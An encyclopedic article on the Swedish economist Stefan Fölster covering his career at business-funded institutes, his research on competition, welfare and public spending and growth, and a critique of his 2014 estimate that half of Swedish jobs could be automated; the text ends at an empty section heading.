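# Stefan Fölster: Swedish economist, former chief economist of the Confederation of Swedish Enterprise and head of Reforminstitutet

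## Who is Stefan Fölster, and what posts has Fölster held?

Stefan Fölster (born 23 June 1959) is a Swedish economist and author. He worked as a researcher for eleven years, then ran the Swedish retail trade's research institute. From about 2001 to about 2012 he was chief economist of the Confederation of Swedish Enterprise (Svenskt Näringsliv), the country's main employers' and business federation. He then led the think tank Reforminstitutet (the Swedish Reform Institute). He has written on economic growth, taxes, the welfare state and public property. *The Public Wealth of Nations* (2015), his book with Dag Detter on how governments manage what they own, made the book-of-the-year lists of *The Economist* and the *Financial Times*.

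In 2014 Fölster estimated that digital technology could replace 53 percent of Swedish employees within 20 years. A report on new jobs and the book *Robotrevolutionen* ("The Robot Revolution") followed in 2015. He took up the subject in his mid-fifties, after working mostly for institutions that Swedish business had created or funded, so who funded each of his posts matters as well as when he held it.

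### Education and the years at IUI

Fölster was born in Germany and is a grandson of Gunnar and Alva Myrdal, who helped shape the Swedish welfare state. He took a bachelor's degree at the University of California, Los Angeles, a master's at Harvard and a doctorate at Oxford. From 1987 to 1998 he worked at Industriens Utredningsinstitut (IUI), a private research foundation in Stockholm now called the Research Institute of Industrial Economics (IFN). Those dates come from a list of everyone who had done research at the institute, published in its anniversary volume, *IFN 1939–2019* (Henrekson 2019). Henrekson warns that the list probably contains a few errors because the compilers had to rely on old yearbooks, reference works and the researchers' own information.

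J. Sigfrid Edström, head of the electrical engineering company ASEA, was the driving force behind IUI, which dates from 1939. He thought that Sweden's two leading business organisations, the Federation of Swedish Industry and the Swedish Employers' Confederation (SAF), were far too cautious in politics. According to IFN's *Our History*, he wanted an independent research body, but with the two organisations as its principals, and had to argue at length with the heads of both. The two organisations provided the base funding, research foundations provided nearly all the rest, and public agencies occasionally commissioned a study, according to IFN's *Brobyggare & ifrågasättare* ("Bridge-builders and Questioners"). According to Henrekson and Jakobsson (2009), in *Vilket värde kan Institutet för Näringslivsforskning tillföra Svenskt Näringsliv och andra finansiärer*, the two organisations merged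 in 2001 into the Confederation of Swedish Enterprise, which took over the base grant. The Confederation also appoints IFN's board.

Sources disagree about how much this arrangement shaped the research. In *Tankesmedjor 2012*, a survey of Swedish think tanks from the left-leaning Arena Idé, Lindström (2012) put the Confederation's grant at 12 million kronor a year. He concluded that the Confederation steers the institute, since it appoints the board and sets the work programme and budget. Henrekson, who was managing director of the institute when he edited the anniversary volume, writes that the principals have never tried to influence results. He says they choose the managing director and make sure the institute works on questions they find relevant, but have little influence beyond that.

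The two accounts agree more than their tone suggests. In both, organised business picks the people in charge and has a say over the research questions. They disagree about whether it also influences the answers, and neither man is a neutral witness, since Henrekson ran the institute and Arena competes with business-funded institutes for influence. Henrekson is fairly open about the tilt in the agenda. He writes that the institute's research is marked by a greater interest in how an economy creates goods than in how it distributes them. That is a legitimate field of study, though it is also the one an employers' organisation would choose.

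The institute's academic output was growing when Fölster arrived. Its researchers had published four to six articles a year in international journals since the mid-1970s, and in the early 1990s this doubled to about ten. They produced 182 working papers in the five years after 1988, up from 98 in the previous five. IUI economists also wrote for the general public, and Fölster did so early on. In November 1994, *Nytt system för utbildning* ("A New System for Education") (Bäckman and Fölster, 1994) presented a proposal on education in the opinion pages of *Dagens Nyheter*, one of Sweden's largest newspapers.

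Several economists moved between IUI and the business organisations. Both of the men who ran IUI in Fölster's time, Gunnar Eliasson until 1994 and Ulf Jakobsson afterwards, had come straight from the post of chief economist at the Federation of Swedish Industry. Henrekson lists two earlier researchers, Lars Vinell and Jan Bröms, who left IUI and later held that same post. Fölster made a similar move when he became chief economist of the merged federation a few years after leaving IUI.

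### Head of HUI

Fölster's next post was as head of Handelns Utredningsinstitut (HUI), a research institute and consultancy for retail and wholesale trade that started in 1968. HUI appears to belong to Svensk Handel, the trade's employers' federation, according to *Emma Hernell*, a profile of a later chief executive on the investor site Zonebourse. Svensk Handel's *The development of commerce* (2025) describes forecasts and analyses that the federation compiles with the institute every year. The institute merged with a sister body for tourism in 2011 and is now called HUI Research. It offers companies and public bodies studies and advice on trade, tourism, consumption and the wider economy.

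No institutional source gives exact dates for Fölster's time at HUI, so 1998 to 2001 is an approximation. He was certainly there by the spring of 1999, since a HUI report with him as first author was criticized that May. The report examined what happens to employment when companies move their head offices out of Sweden. It estimated very high job losses and had a big impact in the media. In *Barockt metodfel i HUIs undersökning* ("Baroque Error of Method in HUI's Study"), Modén and Norbäck (1999) replied that the method had such serious faults that nobody could base any conclusion on it. They considered HUI's definition of a key term the worst fault. Karl-Markus Modén had been Fölster's colleague at IUI until the year before. A single article by opponents does not settle who was right, but it suggests that HUI under Fölster produced applied studies of current political questions, wrote them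 to reach the newspapers, and was open to attack from academic economists for that reason.

### Chief economist of the Confederation

The Confederation of Swedish Enterprise represents private employers and lobbies for them. Its member companies and associations fund it through fees. It also spends heavily on promoting ideas, which Lindström traces to a 1971 memorandum, at first highly secret, by Sture Eskilsson, a director at SAF. Eskilsson proposed that employers try to shift Swedish opinion over the long term instead of only fighting over current issues. The free-market think tank Timbro grew out of that programme in 1978.

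In March 2003, early in Fölster's time as chief economist, the Confederation and an older business fund set up a foundation, Stiftelsen Fritt Näringsliv (the Swedish Free Enterprise Foundation), to give Timbro's work long-term stability. The Confederation provided 300 million of the 319.5 million kronor in starting capital. Under the foundation's statutes, it also names the chair and at least three other board members, so Lindström says it moved an activity outside its own organization without giving up power over it. By Lindström's count, business interests directly or indirectly financed, steered or owned half of Sweden's 26 important think tanks in 2012, and these were by far the richest.

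A federation's chief economist works between this world and academic economics, producing and signing economic analysis that bears on the members' interests and arguing for it in public. The work of Fölster's successors gives a fair picture of the job. In June 2017 a later chief economist, Bettina Kashefi, signed the foreword to *Ett viktigt år har gått* ("An Important Year Has Passed"; Frycklund, Grahn and colleagues, 2017), which took stock of structural reforms, meaning lasting changes to taxes, regulation, education or labour-market rules that should raise growth or employment. The report measured them against the Confederation's long-term goal of making Sweden one of the five richest countries in the world again, and urged the government to use a good economic year to push further reforms through. Lars Jagrén, who co-wrote it, had also been at IUI. Jonas Frycklund, acting chief economist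 in 2022, has produced similar work. Svenskt Näringsliv's page *Jonas Frycklund* lists a reform agenda for the coming parliamentary term, a report on how municipalities lend money to companies they own, and an article in favour of merging Sweden's regions.

The chief economist of the Confederation of Swedish Enterprise is an advocate who uses an economist's tools. Readers of Fölster's work from these years should keep in mind that the employer had a view on which reforms were desirable before the analysis began, though this does not make the analysis wrong.

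Fölster also remained active in research. IME's *Stefan Fölster*, an author page at a Bulgarian think tank, lists his field as entrepreneurship and the organisation and efficiency of industry and the public sector. Its short list of publications includes a 2006 chapter on whether entrepreneurs create jobs, a 2010 article on climate policy in the journal *Ambio*, and a contribution to *Reforming the Welfare State*, published by the University of Chicago Press that same year.

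The same page lists Fölster as chief economist and cites work from 2010, so he still held the post that year or later. He cannot have started before 2001, because the Confederation did not exist until then. Henrekson's list confirms the order of the posts as HUI, the Confederation, then Reforminstitutet, but gives no years. "About a decade" fits all of this, though the exact months he started and left remain uncertain.

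### The title at KTH

Alongside these jobs, Fölster had a position at KTH, the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, but biographies disagree about his title. Some call him an associate professor, while *Stefan Fölster*, from Frivärld, a foreign-policy think tank that has published his reports, calls him a former professor of economics. The university's own description deserves more weight. KTH's *Stefan Fölster writes about Energy fiasco in a debate article* (2013), published in November when he attacked German energy policy in the newspaper *Expressen*, introduced him as adjunct professor at INDEK, its department of industrial economics and management. The IME biography gives the same title about three years earlier, and Fölster used it himself in his 2015 report on new jobs.

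"Adjunct professor" is therefore the right title. In Sweden an adjunct professor works mainly outside the university and teaches or does research there part-time. Universities often use the post to bring in people from industry and public life. Lars Vinell, one of the IUI researchers who became chief economist at the Federation of Swedish Industry, was also an adjunct professor, of financial economics at Stockholm University. "Professor of economics" suggests a full-time academic chair, which Fölster did not have at KTH. Frivärld also exaggerates a little when it describes a place on two newspapers' lists of the year's best books as "the Best Book of the Year".

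### Reforminstitutet and Better Future Economics

After working at the Confederation, Fölster became head of Reforminstitutet. Henrekson gives the title as *vd* (managing director). English-language biographies use "president", a common translation of *vd*.

Reforminstitutet's founding date, founders and source of funding could not be established. Lindström's August 2012 survey of 26 think tanks, some with very small budgets, does not include it. Lindström left out bodies that were too small to matter or that belonged directly to an interest organisation, so Reforminstitutet probably either did not yet exist or was tiny. Either would fit with Fölster leaving the Confederation around that time.

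The missing information on funding makes the institute's work harder to judge, since most Swedish think tanks call themselves independent and, as Lindström argues, their founders and funders often hold a good deal of the power. This is less of a problem for the two automation reports, which were published by the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research (SSF), a public research funder with no stake in the Confederation's programme.

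More recently, Frivärld has described Fölster as director of a think tank called Better Future Economics. An encyclopedia article on Frivärld, *Stockholm Free World Forum*, lists him in that role among the organization's affiliated experts for 2024. Frivärld's account of his career does not mention Reforminstitutet. Better Future Economics could be a new name for the institute, a successor to it or a separate venture, but there is no good evidence to show which.

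Fölster has kept his ties to the business-funded institutes. Frivärld has published three of his reports. One makes seven proposals for the European Union, another argues for a better energy policy on national security grounds, and the third argues for digital alliances instead of digital protectionism. Frivärld began as an offshoot of Timbro, and its base grant comes from Stiftelsen Fritt Näringsliv, a foundation the Confederation helped set up in 2003, when Fölster was the Confederation's chief economist.

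## What has Fölster argued about growth, taxes, welfare and public property?

For two decades before the automation reports, Fölster mainly studied how much Sweden loses from a large public sector and from markets that keep newcomers out. He usually concluded that the losses were large. His evidence is stronger for particular markets, such as taxis and food, than for whole economies. His work on public spending and growth led to a dispute with other Swedish economists that ran from 1998 to 2006.

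### Competition and prices

Fölster counted taxi deregulation as a success even though fares rose. Regulation had fixed fares and limited the number of cabs, and passengers often had to queue. Deregulation brought many more cabs. According to a later summary by Fölster and Peltzman (2010), in *Competition, Regulation, and the Role of Local Government Policies in Swedish Markets*, Burdett and Fölster calculated in 1994 that the average wait had fallen by four minutes a trip, and that passengers valued this time at more than the extra fare.

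In a broader study, Fölster and the University of Chicago economist Sam Peltzman examined what regulation and weak competition cost Sweden as a whole (Fölster and Peltzman, 1997). Their chapter was part of a joint project of the National Bureau of Economic Research in the United States and SNS, a Swedish centre for business and policy studies. *Introduction to "The Welfare State in Transition"* (Freeman, Topel and Swedenborg, 1997) explains that the project paired American with Swedish economists because outsiders question received opinion more readily but can easily get the details wrong. Sweden had just been through a severe crisis in which output fell by about 5 percent between 1990 and 1993. One headline called the Americans "cowboy economists", but most Swedish commentators took the project seriously.

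Until 1993, Swedish firms could legally agree on prices and divide markets among themselves. Around 1990, over a thousand registered cartel agreements affected about 15 percent of all sales of goods and services. Fölster and Peltzman studied manufacturing from 1976 to 1990 and found that cartels had cut output substantially. Once they allowed for the effect of regulation, however, they had trouble finding the rise in prices that would be expected from such a cut. They pointed out that their output figures were more accurate than their price figures, which may explain the result, but their study does not prove the usual claim that cartels raise prices. Regulation had a clearer effect on prices, above all in food, where import barriers were higher than in the European Union and municipalities often used zoning rules to protect the biggest chains.

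In 1990 Swedish prices were roughly 40 percent higher than the country's income level would predict. After Sweden let the krona float in 1992, the gap shrank to about 20 percent, and later to about 15. Much of the gap therefore reflected the exchange rate and had little to do with competition. Lundvall (2000), writing for the Swedish Competition Authority, put Swedish prices about 20 percent above the EU average and 30 percent above the average for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The Authority attributed about half of the OECD gap to factors such as taxes, labour costs and population size. It suspected that weak competition explained part of the rest but, as Fölster and Peltzman acknowledge, presented no evidence.

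Food prices support their argument better. From 1991 to 2003 they rose by only 5 percent, against more than 30 percent for consumer prices as a whole, while import protection fell and new chains entered the market. The results for electricity, railways and other former monopolies are harder to interpret. A government commission found that prices had risen faster than consumer prices in five of six deregulated markets, and inferred that deregulation had not made them cheaper. Fölster and Peltzman object that the commission should have asked what prices would have been without deregulation. They are right, but their own test is loose. They rank eighteen industries on a competition index and show that prices rose faster where competition was weaker. The index, which Fölster's employer, the Confederation, had published in full, includes productivity growth and profit margins, which are partly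 results of competition. Fölster and Peltzman themselves call such correlations "merely suggestive".

By then they thought the remaining problem lay mostly with local government, which funds schools, child care and elderly care and provides most of it. Private suppliers accounted for 9 percent of local public consumption, up from about 4 percent in 1990. They used data on 290 municipalities to relate income and employment to local tax rates, bureaucracy, unfair competition from municipal bodies and the share of private provision. They reported a consistent pattern and wanted economists to give it more attention, but said it was descriptive, not causal.

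### Savings accounts in place of social insurance

Fölster's main proposal for the welfare state was to replace part of social insurance with compulsory personal savings accounts, an idea he set out in a chapter of *The Welfare State in Europe* (2000). Each person would put part of what they now pay in taxes and contributions into an account, and draw on it when unemployed, ill or on parental leave. If the account ran out, the state would provide a guaranteed minimum. Any money left at retirement would go towards a pension.

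Suppose a worker has 200,000 kronor in the account and takes three months of sick leave at 20,000 kronor a month. The balance falls to 140,000 kronor, and the worker loses 60,000 kronor of retirement savings, plus the interest it would have earned. Under ordinary insurance, everyone who pays in would share that cost. Because workers with accounts bear it themselves, they have a reason to keep their time off work short, but they are also less well insured.

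The case for accounts depends on how much the welfare state moves money between different years of the same person's life rather than between rich and poor. Freeman and colleagues summarise work by Erik Norrman and Charles McLure, who found that a substantial part of Swedish redistribution was of the lifetime kind, which people could have arranged through private saving and insurance without the losses that high taxes cause. For someone with steady work and ordinary spells of illness, an account would therefore pay for much the same things as before, with better incentives. People with long illnesses or repeated unemployment would empty their accounts and depend on the guarantee. They would be worse off than under the old system if the guarantee were low, but a generous one would weaken the incentive that justifies the reform.

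Fölster also thought saving mattered for growth. He and Magnus Henrekson, then a colleague at IUI, argued that people who save less have less to offer as security for a loan, so a welfare state that replaces private saving may produce fewer entrepreneurs.

### Public spending and growth in rich countries

Fölster and Henrekson made that argument in *Growth and the Public Sector* (1998), which attacked a review published the year before by three Swedish economists, Jonas Agell, Thomas Lindh and Henry Ohlsson. The three had concluded that neither theory nor evidence could show whether a large public sector helps growth, harms it or has no effect. In their calculations for 23 OECD countries, a weak negative link between growth and the size of the public sector turned slightly positive once they allowed for initial income and the age of the population.

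Fölster and Henrekson replied that comparing countries' averages over twenty years or more was bound to mislead. When a country grows fast, people live longer, so the share of pensioners rises and public spending rises with it. This can hide any harm that spending does to growth. They also thought it wrong to mix rich and poor countries. A small state spends much of its money on things like schools and roads, which help growth. In OECD countries, however, education, infrastructure and research support typically made up less than a fifth of public spending, and differences between countries came mostly from other programmes, particularly transfers. They therefore expected any harm from a large state to show up among rich countries.

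Their main test is in Fölster and Henrekson (2001), in *Growth Effects of Government Expenditure and Taxation in Rich Countries*, published in the *European Economic Review*. It covers 23 OECD countries from 1970 to 1995 (22 for spending), leaving out Turkey and Mexico as too poor. The authors divided the 25 years into five-year periods and estimated an equation of this form:

$$g_{it} = a_i + p_t + \beta G_{it} + \gamma Y_{it} + \delta X_{it} + e_{it}$$

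Here *g* is the annual growth of GDP per head in country *i* during period *t*, and *G* is either taxes or public spending as a share of GDP. *Y* is income at the start of the period, and *X* stands for investment, growth of the labour force and growth of schooling. The term *a* captures permanent differences between countries, such as culture, and *p* captures whatever happened to all the countries at once. The estimate of *β* therefore depends on whether a country grew more slowly, relative to other countries, in periods when its public sector was larger. The paper's preferred version gives less weight to countries whose growth was erratic.

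The estimates vary a good deal with the method. The table shows the change in annual growth, in percentage points, associated with a public sector that is larger by 10 percent of GDP, calculated from the coefficients in Fölster and Henrekson.

| Method | Taxes | Public spending |
|---|---|---|
| OECD, one average per country for 1970–95 | +0.15 (not significant) | +0.18 (not significant) |
| OECD, five-year periods, unweighted | −0.46 (not significant) | −0.74 (significant) |
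| OECD, five-year periods, weighted | −0.55 (not significant) | −0.88 (significant) |
| The weighted version with unemployment added | −0.45 (not significant) | −0.93 (significant) |
| OECD, one-year periods, unweighted | −0.21 (not significant) | +0.25 (not significant) |
| OECD, changes between periods, with instruments | −1.2 (significant) | −1.1 (significant) |
| OECD plus six other rich economies, weighted | −1.07 (significant) | −1.06 (significant) |

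The paper's main estimate is that government spending 10 percentage points higher as a share of GDP goes with growth 0.7 to 0.8 percentage points lower. Its weighted estimate is slightly larger. For taxes, the five-year OECD estimates show growth about half a point lower, which could be due to chance.

Taken literally, the headline estimate implies a large loss of income but not permanently slower growth, because the equation also includes a catch-up effect, by which poorer countries grow faster. On the weighted coefficients, a country that raises spending by 10 points at first grows 0.88 points more slowly. As it falls behind, the catch-up effect raises its growth, and the two effects cancel out once its income has dropped by about a tenth of the OECD average. Most of that drop happens over about two decades.

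Fölster and Henrekson carefully tested whether the result survives a change of control variables, using a demanding procedure called extreme bounds analysis. It re-estimates the equation with every possible set of three extra variables from a list of eleven, and an effect passes only if it keeps its sign, with a margin for error, in every version. On the OECD sample, neither spending nor taxes passed. Spending had a significant negative effect in 74 percent of the regressions and taxes in 44 percent. They then removed national saving from the list, because it includes the government's own saving and so overlaps with the spending they were trying to measure. Spending now passed in every regression, while taxes were significant in 60 percent. The reason for dropping national saving is sensible, but the claim that the OECD result is robust depends on leaving it out.

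Both measures also passed the test when the authors ran it on a wider sample that added Hong Kong, Singapore, Israel, Mauritius and South Korea. Taiwan, the sixth country added in their other estimates, had too little data for this test. They widened the sample because the OECD admits countries partly for their good economic performance, which could bias the results. But the wider sample also has a selection problem, because they chose the new countries by their income in 1995, the last year of the study. South Korea, for example, was rich by then because it had grown by more than 7 percent a year since 1980. The country terms in the equation absorb some of this problem.

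### The argument over cause and effect

A more basic problem is that slow growth can make the public sector larger. In a recession the state pays out more in unemployment benefits while GDP falls, so spending rises as a share of GDP even if parliament changes nothing. This happened in Sweden at the end of the sample period. Output fell from 1990 to 1993, and Freeman and colleagues note that the crisis pushed public spending from an average of 63 percent of GDP in the 1980s to about 70 percent. There was no world recession at the time, so the period terms cannot remove the effect. Sweden in the early 1990s therefore appears in the equation as a country where more spending went with less growth.

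Fölster and Henrekson had two answers to this problem. First, adding unemployment to the equation hardly changed the result for spending. Second, they reasoned that if the business cycle were behind the link, the link should be stronger in annual data than in five-year averages, and they found the opposite. This is a fair point against the business-cycle explanation, but it is also awkward for their own argument, because the estimate for spending became positive and insignificant with annual data.

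They also used instruments to address the problem. An instrument is a variable that affects public spending but has no other connection with the shocks to growth, so economists can use it to isolate the part of spending that slow growth did not cause. They looked at changes from one period to the next and used, among other things, the previous period's level of spending as an instrument. But a change between two periods contains the shocks of both, so if a recession in the earlier period raised spending in that period, the instrument is still connected with the shocks. Using spending from one period further back would avoid this, provided that the shocks do not last. They tried it and report in a footnote that the effects became insignificant, which they attributed to the small number of remaining observations.

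Their opponents concentrated on this weakness. In their answer to the earlier paper, Agell, Lindh and Ohlsson (1998) called its regressions "fundamentally flawed". Using theoretically valid instruments, they found a much smaller and insignificant growth effect. After the 2001 article appeared, Agell, Ohlsson and Skogman Thoursie (2003), in *Growth Effects of Government Expenditure and Taxation in Rich Countries*, again found an insignificant link, which varied greatly with the exact form of the equation. They advised policymakers who want growth to look for evidence other than cross-country regressions.

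Fölster and Henrekson (2006), in *Growth Effects of Government Expenditure and Taxation in Rich Countries. A Reply*, called the criticism unfounded. They wrote that, above all, it did not address their main result, that the most complete versions of the equation had passed the extreme bounds test. This does not answer the objection, because extreme bounds analysis shows whether an estimate survives a change of control variables, and if slow growth raises the spending share, it can do so in every regression. Fölster and Henrekson had made the same argument in the 1998 paper, where they dismissed other researchers' robustness tests on the ground that such tests "have little meaning" when cause and effect run both ways.

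The critics had the stronger argument about causation. They claimed only that this method could not give a reliable answer. They did not show that a large public sector is harmless, because an insignificant estimate from a small sample is compatible with a sizeable effect. In the 1998 paper, Fölster and Henrekson came close to agreeing. They said that their regressions did not settle the issue, and that it would be better to build on detailed evidence about how taxes and benefits change behaviour, if there were a known way to combine it.

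Henrekson later surveyed the field with Bergh in *Government Size and Growth*. They conclude that recent studies following rich countries over time find a significant negative correlation between the size of government and growth. That supports the pattern in the 2001 article, but other economists dispute that the evidence is so unanimous, and even a correlation found in many studies may reflect the same reverse effect. Single cases do not settle the question either. According to figures in Freeman and colleagues, Sweden's income per head fell from 8 percent above the OECD average in 1970 to 2 percent below it in 1990, as the welfare state expanded. But it hardly changed relative to income per head in the United States between 1970 and 1989.

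### Reform, climate and public property

As chief economist of the Confederation, Fölster wrote more about which policies to adopt. In *Yes, Europe Can!* (2009), written with Johnny Munkhammar, he extended his interest in reform from Sweden to Europe, and he returned to the subject in his EU proposals for Frivärld.

In the 2010 *Ambio* article, Fölster and Johan Nyström examined the "green paradox": owners of oil and coal who expect climate policy to shrink their future market have a reason to sell more now, which lowers today's price and raises today's emissions. They also considered other side effects, such as people using more energy when efficiency makes it cheaper. They concluded that climate policies achieve much less than governments generally assume, and that some risk increasing emissions. The strength of this conclusion depends on the size of each effect, and fuel owners can speed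 up sales only as fast as their wells and mines allow. In his later energy report for Frivärld, Fölster argued from national security instead.

*Renaissance for Reforms*, which Fölster wrote with Nima Sanandaji, disputes the common belief that voters punish governments for reform. It draws on 109 governments in OECD countries that completed their term between the mid-1990s and 2012, and argues that reforming governments had, if anything, a better chance of re-election. If a government fell early because its reforms were unpopular, this sample would leave it out and make reform look safer than it is. Popular governments may also dare to reform more, in which case popularity explains both the reforms and the re-election.

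Fölster returned to the subject of state ownership in *The Public Wealth of Nations*, written with Dag Detter, who had led a restructuring of the Swedish state's companies around 2000. They argue that the debate over public or private ownership has distracted attention from how well governments manage what they already own. Many governments do not know what their land, buildings and companies are worth, and ministers who control them directly are tempted to use them for political ends. Fölster and Detter propose that governments list and value their commercial assets, then place them in a national wealth fund, a holding company with a professional board that works at arm's length from ministers. They estimate that the world's public commercial assets are worth at least about 75 trillion dollars, and that better management could raise the yearly return by as much as 3.5 percentage points,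 which would bring in about 2.7 trillion dollars a year.

These totals are rough because most public land and buildings have no market price to look up. A higher return also does not always benefit the public. A fund can earn more by cutting waste or putting idle land to use, but a state company with few competitors can also raise its return by charging customers more. Fölster's 2010 chapter with Peltzman described one such company, Vattenfall, the state-owned power company that remained dominant in the Swedish electricity market after deregulation.

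## How did Fölster arrive at the estimate that half of Swedish jobs could be automated?

In September 2013 two Oxford researchers, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, calculated that 47 percent of American jobs were at high risk of computerisation. Lars Hultman, the physics professor who headed SSF, wondered what the figure would be for Sweden and commissioned Fölster to calculate it. SSF published his report as *Vartannat jobb automatiseras inom 20 år* (2014) ("Every Other Job Will Be Automated within 20 Years"). On 15 June 2014 Fölster and Hultman presented it in a *Dagens Nyheter* article, which Wahl includes in abridged form in *Robotisering*. According to the article's headline, every other person had an occupation that nobody would need in twenty years.

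SSF funds research on automation, robotics and data analysis, so it had some interest in showing that such technology matters, but no obvious reason to favor a particular estimate.

### Earlier work on innovation policy

Fölster's early research on technology examined how governments could encourage it. In *The Art of Encouraging Invention* (1991), a book from his years at IUI, he assessed what the state gains from research grants to companies. Typical studies found that a company increased its research spending by about 40 percent of the grant and used the rest for projects it would have carried out anyway. Fölster also counted the cost of taxation. If raising 100 dollars in tax costs the economy 30 dollars in lost efficiency, and the grant produces 40 dollars of new research, that research has to create 70 dollars of value to break even. He thought marginal projects would seldom reach the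 75 percent return this requires.

In *Innovationsstöd till företag* (1991) ("Innovation Support for Companies"), an article in the journal *Ekonomisk Debatt*, Fölster also looked for better forms of support. He used a survey in which Swedish research managers judged how different kinds of support would have affected real projects. Grants produced about 0.4 kronor of new research per krona in large companies and 0.5 in small ones. When the state instead bought a share of the project, the figures were 0.7 and 0.9. A company that expects a project to be profitable does not want to share the profit, so it seeks this support mainly for projects it would otherwise drop. The exact figures are uncertain because the managers were judging hypothetical offers, but the reasoning is sound. Fölster also wanted agencies to design their programmes as experiments to find out what worked.

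This work prepared the policy proposals in the 2014 report. The forecast itself came from Oxford.

### How Frey and Osborne calculated the risk

In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Frey and Osborne started from O*NET, an American database of the tasks, skills and knowledge each occupation requires. They merged some entries and dropped those without data, which left 702 occupations.

They then worked with a group of machine-learning researchers to pick 70 occupations they felt sure about. They labelled an occupation 1 if state-of-the-art computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and 0 otherwise.

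To extend these judgements to the other 632 occupations, they chose nine O*NET measures of things computers found difficult, which they called bottlenecks. Three concern perception and handling: finger dexterity, manual dexterity and work in cramped spaces. Originality and knowledge of the fine arts stand for creativity. The remaining four are social: perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and caring for others. (Fölster writes of eight bottlenecks but lists all nine.)

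An algorithm learned from the 70 labelled occupations how the nine measures went together with the labels. It then gave every occupation a score, *f*, and turned the score into a probability:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-f}}$$

A score of 0 gives a probability of 50 percent, a score of 2 gives 88 percent and a score of −2 gives 12 percent. To check the algorithm, Frey and Osborne trained it on half of the labelled occupations and tested it on the other half, and repeated this a hundred times. It scored 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, so the labels followed a pattern in the nine measures. But if the researchers had systematically misjudged what computers could do, the algorithm would have reproduced their mistake and scored just as well.

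The experts judged whether whole occupations could be automated with the equipment available at the time. Fölster describes this a little differently, writing that they judged how far computers could take over various tasks during the next two decades. Frey and Osborne added the time limit afterwards, giving it only as "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". The title of the Swedish report changed this to 20 years.

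### Translating the occupations

Johan Kreicbergs, who did the calculation for the SSF report, explains in an appendix how he applied the American probabilities to Swedish occupations. No key linked the American occupational codes directly to the Swedish ones, which dated from 1996, so he converted the American codes to a European system and then to the Swedish one.

The American system divides occupations more finely, so several American occupations often correspond to one Swedish group. Swedish receptionists, for example, correspond to American concierges, with a risk of 21 percent, and hotel clerks, with 94 percent. Kreicbergs weighted the two risks by the number of Americans in each occupation. Because hotel clerks are far more numerous, the Swedish group got 87 percent, compared with about 58 percent for a plain average. This assumes that Sweden has the same mix of concierges and clerks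 as the United States.

When one American code covered several Swedish occupations, Kreicbergs divided its weight among them according to Swedish employment. He split one residual group of engineering technicians so that 87.5 percent went to mechanical engineering, 7.5 percent to chemical engineering and 5 percent to mining. Finally, he merged the occupations into 109 broader groups, which improved the match between the two countries and made the results easier to read, but also hid differences within each group.

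### Half of all jobs

The report's main result is that digital technology could replace 53 percent of Swedish employees within two decades, compared with 47 percent in the United States. Fölster applied that share to all 4.7 million people in work and arrived at 2.49 million jobs. He attributed the gap between the countries mainly to Sweden's larger number of high-risk industrial jobs.

Kreicbergs calculated the number of jobs at risk in each group by multiplying the group's risk by the number of people in it. Shop sales staff had the most jobs at risk, 196,753, because there were about 208,000 of them and their risk was 94.4 percent. Care workers came second with 173,019. Their risk was much lower, 34.1 percent, but there were about 507,000 of them. The table shows some of the groups in the SSF report. The headcounts were calculated by dividing the jobs at risk by the risk.

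| Occupational group | Risk | People, approx. | Jobs at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop sales staff and demonstrators | 94.4% | 208,000 | 196,753 |
| Care workers | 34.1% | 507,000 | 173,019 |
| Sales representatives, buyers and brokers | 71.2% | 186,000 | 132,572 |
| Vehicle drivers | 80.1% | 99,000 | 79,169 |
| Engineers and technicians | 56.4% | 123,000 | 69,272 |
| Business economists, marketing and personnel staff | 46.2% | 109,000 | 50,215 |
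| Cleaners | 64.4% | 72,000 | 46,355 |
| Computer specialists | 11.7% | 101,000 | 11,791 |
| Photographic models | 98.0% | 81 | 79 |

Earlier automation had mostly affected people with little education. That pattern continued in Fölster's table, but he drew attention to the office jobs that were now also at risk, including those of many business economists and technicians. He added that the same technology could make others in these occupations more productive and more sought after. He also expected effects on low-skilled occupations that are hard to automate, such as hairdressing, because people who lost other jobs might crowd into them and push down wages.

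Frey and Osborne estimated the probability that computers could do all the work of an occupation. The 34.1 percent risk for care workers therefore does not mean that a third of them will lose their jobs, or that computers will take over a third of each worker's tasks. Multiplying the probability by the number of workers makes sense as an average over many occupations, but for a single group it gives a number of lost jobs that the method does not predict. Newspapers still printed 173,019 as the number of care jobs that could disappear. In *Dagens Nyheter*, Fölster and Hultman took a milder view of care. They wrote that machines could do much of the practical work and would, they hoped, leave staff more time for people.

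### What the 53 percent measures

The Swedish and American percentages measure different things. Frey and Osborne counted everyone in an occupation with a risk above 70 percent and no one else. The Swedish figure matches the average risk of everyone in the table, weighted by the size of each group. With *p* for a group's risk and *N* for the number of people in it, the two calculations are:

$$\text{US share} = \frac{\sum_{p_i > 0.7} N_i}{\sum_i N_i} \qquad \text{Swedish share} = \frac{\sum_i p_i N_i}{\sum_i N_i}$$

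The American method counts all 208,000 shop sales staff and none of the 507,000 care workers. Applied to the Swedish table, it gives about 1.57 million people, or 42 percent of those covered, compared with 47 percent in the United States. This count is rough, because the Swedish groups are broad and some are close to the cutoff. Sales representatives, buyers and brokers exceed it by about one percentage point. But the report gives no good reason to think Sweden was more exposed than the United States. Even SSF confused the two measures, and the foreword to the sequel, *De nya jobben i automatiseringens tidevarv* ("The New Jobs in the Age of Automation"), describes 53 percent as the share of jobs in occupations that can be automated.

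The report's estimate of 2.5 million jobs also depends on workers missing from its table. The table covers about 3.7 million people, and the jobs at risk in it add up to only 1.97 million. To reach 2.49 million, Fölster had to assume that the remaining million workers faced the same average risk. But he notes that doctors, nurses and university teachers are missing because the American source did not include them. The few health specialists in the table have a risk of 6 percent. If that were typical of the missing million, they would add about 60,000 jobs to the total rather than half a million.

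Fölster thought the missing occupations were also at risk. He wrote that computer systems such as IBM's Watson might eventually diagnose patients better than many doctors, and that free online courses could empty university classrooms. These predictions may be reasonable, but they were not part of the calculation.

He also acknowledged that the figures cover only what is technically possible, and that whether employers would actually automate depends on costs. He thought this made Sweden more exposed, since many people in high-risk occupations earned high wages compared with their counterparts in the United States. The title and the newspaper headline left out this reservation. Nearly three years later, Fölster (2017) was still using slides with the prediction that half of all occupations would become obsolete within 20 years.

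### The four policy conclusions

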